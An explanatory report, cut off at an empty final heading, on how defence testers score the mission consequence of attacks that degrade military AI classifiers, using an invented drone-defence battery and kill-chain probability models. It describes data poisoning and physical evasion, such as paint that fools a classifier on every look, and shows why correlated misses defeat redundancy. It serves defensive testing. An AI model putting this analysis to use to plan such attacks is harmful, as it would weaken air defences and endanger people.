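# Scoring the Mission Consequence of Attacks That Degrade Military AI

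## What is a consequence score, and what does an attack on a military AI model change?

A consequence score rates how bad the result would be if an attack on a system took effect. Defence testers score each attack they can think of against a weapon, sensor or network, and they score its likelihood separately. The rating usually comes from a short ordered scale that runs from a harmless result to a lost mission, and each step on the scale is a severity category. "Severity", "consequence" and "impact", the word in most US documents, mean the same thing here.

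A scale like this is easy to apply when an attack shuts something down. It is much harder to apply to a machine-learning model, such as one that picks out targets in sensor data, because an attacker can leave the model running but make it wrong more often. The severity of such an attack depends on how many extra mistakes the model makes, when it makes them, and what the crew does with its output.

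### Likelihood, consequence and the matrix

*Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees* (Bryant, 2025) takes its definition of risk from the glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems, a US government body that sets security rules for sensitive systems. The glossary defines risk as a measure of how far an event threatens an organisation, which typically depends on the harm the event would do and the likelihood that it happens. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. In Bryant's example, a system with a 10% chance of losing 50% of its mission capability has an "expected mission loss" of 5%.

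Multiplying requires real percentages, which testers often lack. The US Department of Defense, which calls itself the Department of War in its 2026 documents, describes the coarser traditional method in its *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026). Testers score an attack's likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5, then plot likelihood on the vertical axis of a grid and consequence on the horizontal axis. The attack's position in one of the grid's 25 cells gives its level of risk.

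The scores come from an exercise that resembles a wargame. An operational team plans a realistic mission with the system, an opposing team proposes cyber attacks to stop it, and a control team referees. Afterwards, the leader of the operational team assigns each attack a consequence number, and the leader of the opposing team assigns it a likelihood number. Experts then review the list row by row and accept or change both numbers. The operational team has to record what operators would do and what they would see happen to the mission, which is not the same as what happens inside the system. This matters for AI because a finding that the model detects a fifth fewer targets describes the system, and someone still has to work out the effect on the mission.

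The experts use these scores to recommend whether to test each attack, accept the risk, fix the weakness, or analyse the attack further. The guide advises using test resources on attacks that are possible in practice and could have serious consequences, such as loss of life or mission failure. The consequence score therefore partly determines which attacks are tested first. If a team rates an attack on a model as minor because the system stays up, the test that might have measured the damage gets lower priority.

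This kind of exercise is generally called a mission-based cyber risk assessment. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual in force since February 2026, defines it as the analytical process of identifying, estimating, assessing and prioritising risks based on how cyber effects on the systems in use would affect operational missions. The table-top exercise is one way to carry it out. Whatever the method, assessors must use current threat intelligence, a list of known vulnerabilities and an analysis of which functions are essential to the mission, and they must repeat the work as the system or the threat changes.

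Under that definition, flaws are ranked by their effect on the mission, so a major flaw in a component that no mission task relies on should rank below a modest flaw in one that the whole mission depends on. The manual also requires the results to inform future testing and not to limit it, so a low score does not formally rule out a test. When the budget is limited, though, a low score may still keep a test from being run.

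### Three probabilities that are easy to mix up

In these exercises, "likelihood" refers to an attack's technical feasibility or chance of success, not the chance that an enemy will try it. The Department of War's table-top guide tells participants to rate technical feasibility, for instance by the attack's cost and chance of success, and to leave out the adversary's intent unless intelligence staff are there to judge it. Bryant also leaves the question of whether an adversary will attack to intelligence experts. He considers only the chance that an attempted attack creates a mission effect, which he compares to the chance that a missile hits the aircraft it was fired at.

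A consequence score rates how an attack would affect the mission if it succeeded. The likelihood of success is scored separately and can depend on a different condition. In one of the guide's notional results, the attack would leave the system unable to perform its mission if it succeeded, and it is likely to succeed if the adversary already has a foothold on the network.

When an attack disables a server, likelihood and consequence are fairly easy to separate. The server either goes down or it does not, and if it does, the crew can say fairly well what they lose. An attack on an AI model adds another probability, because the attack can fully succeed in making the model miss more targets and the mission may still succeed. The chance that the mission fails once the model is degraded is part of the consequence, because it describes how bad things are after the attack has taken effect.

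Testers can easily count the chance that a successful attack makes the mission fail under likelihood, when it belongs under consequence. Suppose an attack on a model works half the time, and the mission fails one time in five when the attack works. The overall chance of mission failure is then one in ten. A team that lowers the likelihood score to reflect that one in ten, and then lowers the consequence score because the mission usually survives, has counted the one in five twice. Testers can avoid this by writing down what counts as success for the attacker before scoring anything. For an AI model, success should mean a stated loss of performance, and mission failure should affect only the consequence score.

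Bryant's product can also hide the difference. An expected loss of 5% could mean a 10% chance of losing half the capability or a certain loss of 5% of it, and a commander would treat those situations differently.

### What a classifier does, and how testers measure it

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as radar returns into drones and birds. Programmers write the decision rules of ordinary software by hand, whereas a classifier derives its rules from patterns in many labelled examples, called training data. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, describes such models as "often complex and stochastic", meaning that chance affects their behaviour, and warns that they commonly depend on operating conditions in ways that are hard to predict.

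For each object, the classifier produces a label and a confidence, a number usually between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the label is to be correct. The decision threshold is the confidence at which the software starts to treat an object as a target. With a lower threshold, the system catches more real targets but also reports more objects that are not targets.

Testers describe the result with a few ratios. Suppose 100 vehicles pass a road camera, and 10 of them are military trucks, the targets. The classifier reports 12 military trucks, and 8 of those reports are correct.

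- Detection probability is the chance that a real target is recognised as one. Here it is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Machine-learning researchers call the same quantity recall.
- False alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the model reports as targets. Four of the 90 other vehicles set off a report, so it is a little over 4%.
- Precision is the share of reported targets that really are targets: 8 out of 12, or two thirds.

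Precision depends on the traffic as well as on the model. If only one vehicle in the hundred were a truck, most of the reports would be false, even with the same detection probability and false alarm rate. Testers check confidence separately by measuring calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the vehicles that a well-calibrated model labels "truck" with 0.9 confidence, about nine in ten are trucks.

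This classifier misses two trucks in ten even before anyone attacks it. An offline server can be compared with a working one, but a model's baseline is an error rate, and the damage from an attack is the increase in that rate. The Department of War's manual tells test teams to baseline system performance before a cyber test. Without that step, a tester could not tell how many of a classifier's errors the attack caused.

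### What an attack changes

The two most important kinds of attack here, evasion and data poisoning, can both work without stopping any software from running. In evasion, the attacker alters the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong answer. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the model's training data. The 2026 manual's definition of data poisoning requires the tampering to be deliberate and aimed at making an AI system perform worse.

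In a small Army experiment described in *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, Yu and Chopra trained image classifiers and took smartphone photographs of 1/35-scale plastic replicas of two vehicles, the M2 Bradley infantry fighting vehicle and the M1064 mortar carrier. They found that physical changes to a vehicle's appearance degraded the classifier's performance. The classifier still produced labels, but they were less accurate. Replicas of two vehicles are thin evidence of how large the effect would be on a battlefield sensor.

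Binary compromise is the assumption that a function is either intact or lost. Yu and Chopra instead produced probabilistic degradation, a change in how often, when or how confidently a model errs while the system keeps working. Cyber testers do consider degradation. The table-top guide lists "degrade" alongside "deny" and "destroy" among the sample objectives for the opposing team, and suggests asking what would happen to the mission if each system were in a degraded or failed state. The difficulty comes later, when the operational team must turn "degraded" into a number from 1 to 5. The next section covers how existing scales word the middle steps.

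Degradation of a model takes three forms, and an attack can cause more than one of them.

An attack can make a model produce more errors, lowering its detection probability or raising its false alarm rate by roughly the same amount all the time. When an attacker takes a server offline, the screen goes blank, and the crew notices and switches to whatever backup they have. A classifier that makes more errors still fills the screen with labels. Most of the labels are right and nothing marks the wrong ones, so the crew may have no reason to switch to the backup.

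**Shifted confidence** leaves the labels right about as often as before, but the model's confidence scores no longer match its accuracy. A model may assign 0.95 to labels that are right only seven times in ten, or 0.5 to labels that are nearly always right. Crews use confidence to decide which objects to check by eye, and software may use it to decide which to pass on without a check. With shifted scores, crews will check the wrong objects, and software that relies on the scores will pass on the wrong ones. An offline server can't mislead anyone this way because it produces no output.

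An attack can make a military AI model fail intermittently. The model may perform normally for days, then fail at dusk, against one shape of aircraft, or for ten minutes in the middle of a raid. A test at any time during a server outage will find the fault, but a test of the model on an ordinary afternoon may find nothing, and the model's average accuracy over a month hardly changes. The effect on the mission depends on whether the model fails when the enemy arrives, and an enemy who caused the failure may be able to arrange that.

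### The drone-defence example

The rest of the report uses one invented case. An air-defence battery, a unit with its own sensors and weapons, protects a base against drones. Software joins readings from the battery's radar and cameras into tracks, each representing a single moving object. A classifier sorts the tracks into hostile drones, friendly aircraft and birds, and the battery fires at those classified as hostile drones. Ten drones attack, and the mission fails if more than three get through.

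That last figure is the mission threshold, the stated result below which the mission counts as failed. Here the battery must stop at least seven of the ten drones. The classifier is one link in the effects chain, the steps from finding a target to assessing the strike, each of which must work for the mission to succeed. A drone may get through because the model misclassified it as a bird, because the radar didn't detect it, or because the battery fired and missed.

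Now suppose an attack has lowered the classifier's detection probability. Every computer is running, the operators are at their consoles, and the display looks normal. In some raids three drones or fewer will get through, as before, but in others four or five will. The operational team has to give this situation a single consequence score.

One team member says 5, because all ten drones could get through and wreck the base. Another says 2, because the battery still works and will beat off most raids. Both outcomes are possible. The table-top guide suggests looking at the worst case when an attack has many variants, but that does not settle the disagreement. A healthy classifier could also miss all ten drones, though very rarely, so the worst outcome is the same with or without the attack. A team that scored by the worst outcome would give a 5 to every attack on the classifier, including one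 that barely affected it. Scoring by the typical outcome can understate a fairly serious attack, because the battery may defeat the typical raid both before and after it.

The attack has changed the chance that more than three drones get through. To score it, the team needs to know how large that change is and which severity category it belongs in. The scoring method also has to work when an attack changes only the classifier's confidence and leaves its labels as accurate as before, or when the classifier fails for ten minutes a day.

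## What do existing severity scales say about partial loss?

The team scoring the attack on the drone-defence battery can use one of several severity scales already in US defence and federal documents. Each has steps between no harm and the worst case, and some describe a function that still works but less well. However, these middle steps are poorly defined. Some scales define them in dollars or minutes, which are of little use for scoring a model that misses more drones. Others use words such as "partial" and "significantly" without giving figures.

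Safety engineers use the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), which sorts accidents into four severity categories. Cybersecurity staff use three impact levels from FIPS 199, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2004 for federal information systems. CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, applies the same levels to military and intelligence systems. NIST's guide to risk assessments, SP 800-30, adds a level at each end to make five. Teams that run a cyber table-top exercise score from 1 to 5, and the Department of War's guide to the exercise includes a sample scale for mission impact.

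| Scale | Steps | Wording of the middle steps | What it grades | Numbers attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Negligible, marginal, critical, catastrophic | Marginal: an injury that costs at least one work day. Critical: permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Injury, environmental damage, money | Dollars, people, work days |
| FIPS 199 and CNSSI 1253 | Low, moderate, high | Low: effectiveness "noticeably reduced". Moderate: "significantly reduced" | Mission capability, assets, money, harm to people | None |
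| SP 800-30 | Very low to very high | Much the same wording as FIPS 199 | Operations, assets, people, other organisations, the nation | Bands from 0 to 100, with no unit |
| Table-top guide (sample) | 1 to 5 | 2: "marginally impacted". 3: partial loss of functionality. 4: major loss | Mission capability, data loss, system performance, delay | Minutes and hours, for delay only |

No scale in the table attaches a probability to a consequence.

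### Reduced effectiveness in the federal impact levels

FIPS 199 rates the harm that would follow if information or a system lost its confidentiality, integrity (protection from unauthorised alteration or destruction) or availability. At the low level, the organisation can still perform its primary functions, but noticeably less well, and at the moderate level, significantly less well. Only at the high level can it no longer perform one or more of them. Two of the three levels therefore describe partial loss, and the definitions refer to both the extent and the duration of the degradation.

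The definitions don't give figures for "noticeably" or "significantly", and they leave each organisation to decide what its primary functions are. The choice of primary function can matter more than the choice of figures. An attack that makes the battery miss more drones reduces its effectiveness if its primary function is to detect and engage them, but may stop it from performing its primary function if that function is to keep the base safe.

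SP 800-30 lets assessors score impact on a scale of 100, with 21 to 79 for moderate impact and 80 to 95 for high. These scores help assessors rank many risks against each other, but they have no unit and are not tied to a measured loss, so losing a third of a classifier's detections does not translate to a score of 33.

The levels also differ in purpose from a consequence score, because an organisation assigns them to a system in advance to determine which security controls to install. The battery's software would keep the same levels whether an attack lowered its detection probability by two points or thirty.

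### AI systems go through the same process

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) doesn't refine the levels for AI. Owners categorise an AI system as they would any other: they identify the mission it supports and the information it handles, then set a level for each of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The guide warns that poor data security could lead to a model that makes "misinformed choices" or gives biased outputs. That comes close to describing probabilistic degradation, but the guide provides no way to grade how misinformed the choices are.

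The guide explicitly sets no performance expectations for AI systems, and refers readers for those to a toolkit from the department's Chief Digital and AI Officer and to the use cases of individual parts of the department. It also leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance.

This is a reasonable division of labour, since a general cybersecurity guide could hardly set a detection probability for every sensor in the armed forces. But it means that a system's impact level and its performance requirement come from different documents, so a tester who finds that a model misses its requirement still has to work out what impact level the shortfall represents.

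The same guide recommends that owners review an AI system's outputs at least at every re-authorisation, checking what kinds of information the system produces and whether the impact level still fits. It leaves any change of category to the official who authorises the system. If a model produces the same kinds of label less accurately, owners have no obvious reason to reconsider the impact level.

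### The table-top guide's sample scale

The Department of War's sample scale comes closest to what the battery's team needs because it grades the mission directly. A score of 1 means "fully mission capable", 2 means "partial to fully" mission capable, 3 means "partially mission capable", 4 means "non to partially" mission capable, and 5 means "non-mission capable".

Three more columns help the team choose a row. One grades lost data by its sensitivity, from none to classified. Another grades system performance, from no impact through partial loss to total loss of functionality. The last grades mission delay. A delay under five minutes scores 1, five to 30 minutes scores 2, 30 minutes to an hour scores 3, one to two and a half hours scores 4, and anything longer scores 5.

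Delay is the only column with measurable boundaries, and what counts as a long delay depends on the mission. The guide's sample mission is a 24-hour surveillance flight over a terrorist camp, in which two aircraft take turns of up to six hours on station. A four-minute interruption would do little harm to that mission. A drone raid might last only ten minutes, and the same interruption could decide its outcome but would still score 1 in the delay column.

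The guide presents all of this as notional. Teams can choose their own columns and do not have to write criteria for every row, but they should at least define what fully, partially and non-mission capable mean for their own system and mission. If a team defines only those three levels, the middle one covers everything from a barely measurable loss of accuracy to a nearly useless model, so the scale would hardly separate one degraded model from another.

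According to the guide, the control team should also draft the scale before the exercise, the operational team should refine it during the exercise, and the control team should settle it during the analysis afterwards, so that every attack gets a consistent and repeatable score. For a degraded model, the early draft matters most. If nobody has decided beforehand how much lost performance counts as "major", the team's opinion of a particular attack may influence where it sets the boundary.

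### A "high impact" finding about denied data

Standard (2025), in *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience*, a Pentagon briefing on cyber testing, uses an invented system for managing emergency vehicles to show how a rating can look in practice. The briefing carries a disclaimer that it does not reflect official policy. The system has a central cloud hub, a gateway that handles communication with the vehicles, and staff terminals. Its three missions are to provide communications, manage the fleet and manage the emergency response.

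In the sample finding, an attacker disables the connection that carries navigation data from the gateway to the terminal, so the terminal can no longer show where the vehicles are. Standard linked this to the fleet mission and rated it "High Impact" because denying the data could have several "severe or catastrophic" effects on the mission. FIPS 199 uses the same words for its high level.

The finding does not include how many vehicles would vanish from the display, for how long, or how much later an ambulance would arrive. Most people would accept the rating because losing sight of an entire fleet is plainly serious, but that reasoning is harder to apply to a system that is wrong part of the time. The finding also gives a single rating to attacks that delete the data and attacks that change it. A dispatcher with a blank map will radio the drivers, but one whose map shows one vehicle in five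 on the wrong street may send the wrong ambulance without suspecting the map. Elsewhere, in describing a test of corrupted vehicle data, the briefing does list incorrect dispatch decisions among the possible effects, along with danger to responders and victims.

The briefing also contains exact numbers for partial loss, in its requirements for how the system should behave after a compromise:

- It must switch to a "Limited Functionality Mode" within 60 seconds of detecting the compromise.
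- In that mode, it must still send vehicle locations with a delay of no more than 10 seconds and report vehicle status to within 5%.
- Basic emergency communications must succeed 90% of the time.
- Within 15 minutes of someone fixing the compromise, it must try to restore full functionality automatically.

Testers can measure all of these, so they can define partial loss in numbers. However, the numbers set a pass mark, and the severity rating is a separate judgement in words. If emergency calls got through 80% of the time, the system would fail its requirement, but the briefing would not show whether the effect on the fleet mission was marginal or severe. A pass mark also brings back the binary assumption, because 89% and 20% both fail.

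The system also enters the reduced mode only when it detects a compromise, such as unauthorised code or corrupted data. An enemy who repaints drones so that a classifier mistakes them for birds adds no code to the battery's computers and corrupts no files, so the classifier would keep giving wrong answers in full-functionality mode.

### The safety standard grades accidents

MIL-STD-882E has the most precise severity categories of any scale here. A loss of less than $100,000 is negligible, and one of $10 million or more is catastrophic, as is any death. The categories apply to mishaps, which the standard defines as events that cause unintentional death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment.

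The list does not include mission failure. If a fault disabled a base's radar for a night without hurting anyone or breaking anything, the event would be rated negligible at most, even if enemy scouts flew over the base undetected. A technician's death during routine maintenance would be rated catastrophic, even if it did not affect the mission. These ratings make sense for safety engineers, who need to compare accidents across very different equipment, but they make the table a poor source of mission consequence scores.

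The scales also number severity in opposite directions, which can cause mistakes. In the safety standard, category 1 is catastrophic and category 4 is negligible, while on the table-top scale 1 is harmless and 5 is the worst. A program that keeps safety and cyber scores in the same spreadsheet needs to convert one set.

Using the severity table without the rest of the standard causes a more serious problem. Safety engineers give each hazard a severity category and one of six probability levels, from "frequent" to "eliminated", for the chance of a mishap. Suppose an attack makes the battery's classifier mistake friendly aircraft for hostile drones more often. The worst result is still death, so the severity stays catastrophic. But the probability level may rise from "remote" to "occasional", which would raise the risk from serious to high in the standard's matrix. The standard can therefore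 account for a degraded model through the probability level.

The likelihood score in a cyber table-top exercise covers only the chance that the attack succeeds. A team that combines this score with the safety standard's severity categories therefore has no place to record that the model errs more often after the attack. The Department of Defense lets programs replace the standard tables with tailored definitions, but these must derive from the originals and receive formal approval.

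### Software control categories and the criticality index

The safety standard treats software separately because the probability that a single software function will fail is hard to determine and can't be derived from past data. Instead of probability, it uses five software control categories, based on how much control the software has over dangerous equipment.

1. **Autonomous** software controls the equipment with no possibility for anyone or anything to detect a problem and step in safely.
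2. **Semi-autonomous** software controls the equipment but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to step in. Software that displays information on which an operator must act immediately also belongs here.
3. **Redundant fault tolerant** software needs something or someone else to complete each command, and independent backups cover each hazard.
4. **Influential** software gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
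5. **No safety impact** covers everything else.

Combining the control category with the severity category gives a software criticality index, in which 1 is the most critical:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
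| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how thoroughly developers must check the software. At index 1 they have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 4 they only have to run safety tests. If developers skip any of the index 1 work, the program manager must either pay for it or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk.

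This index depends on what the software controls and on the worst accident it could contribute to. Neither changes when an attacker makes the model less accurate, so an intact classifier and a badly degraded one have the same index. The index is therefore unsuitable as a consequence score for an attack, and the standard itself states that the matrix is not an assessment of risk.

The index is also an awkward fit for machine learning. Four of the five kinds of work required at index 1 involve studying documents and code, which don't contain the decision rules that a classifier learned from its training data. Safety testing still works, so the assessment of a classifier has to rely on it more.

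The argument for leaving out probability is also weaker for a classifier than for ordinary software, because testers can run a classifier on thousands of labelled examples and count its errors. The battery's detection probability of 0.90 is that kind of figure. The standard's caution is still partly justified, since the figure holds only for conditions like those of the test, and an attacker will try to create different ones.

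The control categories do help in one way, by making a team write down who could catch the model's mistakes. The battery's classifier is autonomous if the battery fires automatically with no time to intervene, and semi-autonomous if the crew has time to stop a launch. Category 3 assumes that the system detects and announces its faults and can recover when the software "fails, malfunctions, or degrades". A team might argue for that category because a crew member has to press the button, but a classifier that misses more drones without warning doesn't meet the assumption, and a crew member who sees only its labels can't correct for drones that it has labelled as birds.

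### Placing the battery on each scale

Suppose the attack cuts the battery's detection probability from 0.90 to 0.60. For simplicity, assume that the sensors track all ten drones and that the battery destroys every drone the classifier recognises. The average number of drones the battery stops per raid then falls from nine to six, one fewer than it needs. Results vary between raids, so the battery will still win some of them.

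Under **FIPS 199 and CNSSI 1253**, a team could defend rating the attack's impact as either moderate or high. The degraded battery still shoots down most of the drones, which fits the "significantly reduced" effectiveness of a moderate impact. It also falls short of its threshold in an average raid, which fits the high level's inability to perform a primary function. The high level also includes harm to people that involves loss of life, but this criterion doesn't distinguish a degraded battery from a healthy one. Any drone that reaches the base could kill someone, and even a healthy battery lets one in ten through.

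It is also unclear which security property, if any, the attack damaged. If the attacker poisoned the training data, the battery lost integrity because someone altered information without authority. If the attacker repainted the drones instead, nobody altered any information in the system, and the battery kept its confidentiality, integrity and availability in the FIPS 199 sense even though it misses four drones in ten.

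The same disagreement applies to SP 800-30 and carries over into the final result. In the guide's risk matrix, an attack with a high likelihood is a moderate risk if its impact is moderate and a high risk if its impact is high. One assessor's reading of the word "significantly" could therefore determine whether the attack is tested.

The columns of the table-top sample scale give this attack different scores. It leaks no data and delays nothing, so it scores 1 in both of those columns. It scores 3 or 4 for system performance, depending on whether the team counts the loss as partial or major. For mission capability, it scores 3 if the team considers that the battery still works, or 5 if the team considers that a battery that loses the average raid can't do its job. The team could therefore justify nearly any score, depending on which column it relies on.

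Under MIL-STD-882E, a missed enemy drone may not count as a mishap, because a mishap involves unintentional harm and the enemy intends the harm. If the team includes it anyway, the severity is catastrophic because someone could die, as it already was at 0.90.

The attack doesn't change the category on the safety standard. It can change the category on the other scales, but their wording doesn't determine by how much. The table-top guide lets a team write its own columns, so the battery's team could replace the delay column with the chance that more than three drones get through. The team would still have to choose the boundaries between scores, but everyone would at least be arguing about the same quantity. To fill in the column, the team needs to know that chance at detection probabilities of both 0.90 and 0.60.

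## How does lower detection, targeting or navigation accuracy change the chance of mission success?

The team wants to know the probability that at most three of the ten drones get through, before and after the attack. This depends on the probability of detecting each drone, but also on whether the battery hits the drones the classifier recognises and whether the classifier gets another chance at those it missed. A drop in detection probability can therefore reduce the battery's chance of success a lot or only a little, depending on how many more chances the classifier gets and whether the attack degrades those too.

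### The effects chain as a product

US forces commonly break an engagement into six steps: find the target, fix its location, track it, choose a weapon for it (a step they call "target"), engage it and assess the damage. Military writers usually call this sequence a kill chain. *Probabilistic Models for Military Kill Chains* (Adams, Kyer, Lee and colleagues, 2025) treats each step as an event that either succeeds or fails, and a failure at any step ends the chain. The Pentagon's operational test office funded the work.

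Call the chance that the first step succeeds p₁, the chance that the second succeeds if the first did p₂, and so on. The first two steps both succeed with probability p₁ × p₂. Adding the third step multiplies this by p₃, and after six steps:

P(chain succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

In general, each factor would have to be conditional on all the steps before it. Here it is enough to condition on the previous step, because that step could only have succeeded if all the earlier ones had.

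The "engage" factor that testers fill in is how often the weapon hits the targets passed on by the earlier steps, which may differ from how often it hits targets in general. For example, a classifier under attack might recognise only large, slow drones. Those are also easier to hit, so the engagement factor could rise while the detection factor falls.

In their worked example, Adams and colleagues give each of the first three steps a 0.9 probability of success and each of the last three 0.8. The whole chain then succeeds with probability 0.373, so it fails more often than it works even though each step is fairly reliable. If an attack cut the "find" step from 0.9 to 0.6, a loss of one third, the chain's probability would also fall by a third, to about 0.249. Cutting any other step by a third would have the same effect, as long as nothing in the chain can make up for a failure.

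Although each step in this model is a yes-or-no event, the product can record a loss of any size.

The model handles time less well. Adams and colleagues account for it only by requiring each step's probability to include finishing soon enough. This makes it awkward to represent a classifier that still recognises most drones but takes longer to do so. Rice (2022, *Phalanx*) instead defines success as completing every step within a fixed window, so each second spent finding the target leaves less time for the rest. For the search, he uses a formula Koopman set out in 1946. Under unchanging conditions, the chance of detection within a time t is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of detection.

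Slower detection does less harm when an air-defense battery has time to spare. Suppose its sensor takes 20 seconds on average to find a drone, and an attack increases this to 30 seconds. The chance of finding the drone in time falls from 95% to 86% if the battery has a full minute, and from 63% to 49% if it has only 20 seconds.

*Modeling Kill Chains Probabilistically* (Farrell and Wilkening, 2020) notes that analysts frequently use fixed estimates for the times in a kill chain, which give a yes-or-no answer on whether a force can reach the target in time. With fixed estimates, a slower classifier would appear to cause no loss until the chain took longer than the time available, and then a total loss. Farrell and Wilkening instead use probability distributions for the times, which give the probability of reaching the target in time.

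### Three looks at ten drones

For the drone-defence battery to stop a drone, the classifier must first recognise it. The battery then stops it with probability 0.8. As before, this assumes that the sensors track every drone, and it ignores birds misclassified as drones, which could use up interceptors. Assessment doesn't affect the result, because a crashed drone can't reach the base whether or not anyone confirms the crash.

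If the classifier gets one look at each drone, the unattacked battery stops the drone with probability 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the attacked battery with probability 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48, a third less. But the classifier gets more than one look as each drone approaches. Suppose it gets three, and recognising the drone once is enough.

If the looks are independent, the chance of missing a drone on all three is the product of the chances of missing it on each. Before the attack, that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the classifier recognises a drone with probability 0.999. After the attack, it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, and the probability of recognition is 0.936. The attack therefore lowers recognition by 30 percentage points on a single look but by about six over three looks. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the chance of stopping a drone, which is 0.799 before the attack and 0.749 after it.

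To get from one drone to ten, call the chance that a drone gets through q. If the drones' fates are independent, the chance that exactly x of them get through is:

P(x) = C(10, x) × q^x × (1 − q)^(10−x)

C(10, x) is the number of ways to choose x drones out of ten. For the attacked battery, q is 1 − 0.749 = 0.251, and the team works through the cases that count as success:

- No drone gets through: 0.749^10 = 0.055.
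- One gets through: 10 × 0.251 × 0.749^9 = 0.186.
- Two get through: 45 × 0.251² × 0.749^8 = 0.281.
- Three get through: 120 × 0.251³ × 0.749^7 = 0.251.

These add up to about 0.77, compared with about 0.88 for the healthy battery, so the attack raises the chance of losing the base from 12% to 23%.

*A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) uses the same binomial sum for defences against nuclear missiles. Real requirements can take this form. For example, US planners wanted 95% confidence of destroying 95% of an incoming attack, which Wilkening interpreted as a 0.95 chance that no more than one warhead in 20 gets through.

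If the classifier either recognises a drone on all three looks or misses it on all three, the second and third looks add nothing. The chance of stopping a drone goes back to 0.72 for the healthy battery and 0.48 for the attacked one, so the attack lowers the chance of mission success from about 0.70 to 0.14.

| Drones that get through | Independent looks, healthy | Independent looks, attacked | Looks that always agree, healthy | Looks that always agree, attacked |
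|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.106 | 0.055 | 0.037 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.267 | 0.186 | 0.146 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.302 | 0.281 | 0.255 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.202 | 0.251 | 0.264 | 0.099 |
| **At most 3** | **0.88** | **0.77** | **0.70** | **0.14** |

A test that scored the classifier one image at a time would show the same drop, from 0.90 to 0.60, in both halves of the table.

### Why an attack makes misses repeat

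Looks are most plausibly independent when the cause of a miss changes from moment to moment. In *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for the perception software in self-driving cars, errors in locating an oncoming car can count as independent if rain or snow causes them, but not if the car's reflective surface does, because that surface is still there in the next frame.

Most attacks on a classifier resemble the reflective car. The physical changes that Yu and Chopra made to their model vehicles would stay in place from one photograph to the next, and so would paint on a drone. In a poisoned classifier, the fault is inside the model, which processes every look at every drone. The enemy also has a reason to prefer a pattern that works on all three looks.

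An attack can make a battery's looks correlated even if they were independent before. Suppose each drone has a one in three chance of carrying paint that defeats the classifier on every look, and the classifier still recognises unpainted drones with probability 0.90 per look. The average chance of recognising a drone on a single look is then two thirds of 0.90, or 0.60. Over three looks, however, the battery recognises only two thirds of the drones, because further looks at a painted one don't help. The battery's chance of success falls from 0.88 to about 0.23.

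A second sensor gives less protection than it might seem to. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports preliminary results on the errors of neural networks, the kind of model behind most image classifiers, and concludes that designers cannot simply assume that such systems fail independently, even when they use different sources of data. The finding does not directly cover sensors that differ physically, such as a camera and a radar. Paint that fools a camera may not affect a radar, so a separate radar classifier could restore some of the lost protection. The battery in the example, however, has only one classifier for both sensors.

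The figure of 0.14 is the pessimistic end of the range, because a pattern may work only from certain angles or distances, and both change as the drone flies in. The baseline of 0.88, with no attack, is optimistic, because some drones are hard to recognise on every look, such as a small one against a dark hillside. The true baseline probably lies between 0.70 and 0.88.

Testers can better estimate how much repeated looks at the same drone depend on each other if they group their results by drone. With a single-look detection probability of 0.60, a system would miss about 6% of drones on all three looks if the looks were independent, and 40% if they always agreed. Testers can't distinguish these cases from a log that keeps only the total number of correct labels.

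Misses can also be correlated across drones. Suppose all ten are the same model in the same paint, which the classifier can recognise only in some light. If it recognises the whole raid six times in ten and none of it the other four, the battery's chance of success is 0.6 × 0.88, or about 0.53, compared with 0.14 when misses are independent. The battery stops 4.8 drones on average in both cases. Correlation helps here because stopping the average number would not be enough to succeed. The 0.53 does not show that all ten drones get through in the other four raids.

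### Why extra interceptors don't make up for missed drones

A crew that is losing raids might respond by firing two interceptors at each drone. Wilkening's model has a formula for the result. The chance of destroying a target is the chance that no common failure occurs, multiplied by the chance that at least one shot works:

K = P(no common failure) × [1 − (1 − k)^n]

Here k is the chance that one shot works and n is the number of shots. A common failure is one that defeats every shot at the target. Wilkening's examples include failing to detect or track the target and mistaking a warhead for a decoy. For the battery, a common failure would be the classifier labeling a drone as a bird on every look, so that nobody fires at it.

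If one interceptor stops a recognised drone with probability 0.8 and shots are independent, two stop it with probability 0.96. Where the classifier's looks always agree, using two raises the attacked battery's chance of success from 0.14 to about 0.32. Even a weapon that never misses would raise it only to 0.38, because the classifier never recognises four drones in ten. The same weapon would give the healthy battery a 0.99 chance. Extra interceptors therefore compensate well for weapon misses but poorly for an attack on the classifier, so a team that counts them as a backup should check which step they back up.

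Shots can also fail together. In appendix 8 of *Shielded from Oversight*, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), a US advocacy group, says it is not completely realistic to assume that failures are uncorrelated in the system that defends the United States against long-range missiles. The same component might fail in every interceptor, or enemy countermeasures might confuse the defence.

Values of k can also be far lower in war than in tests. Wilkening reports that designers in the late 1990s expected new interceptors to achieve about 0.80 to 0.85. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Patriot system apparently achieved between 0.09 and 0.25, and possibly less, against badly built Iraqi missiles that broke up and swerved in flight. The Iraqis hadn't planned this as a countermeasure.

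### Aiming and navigation errors

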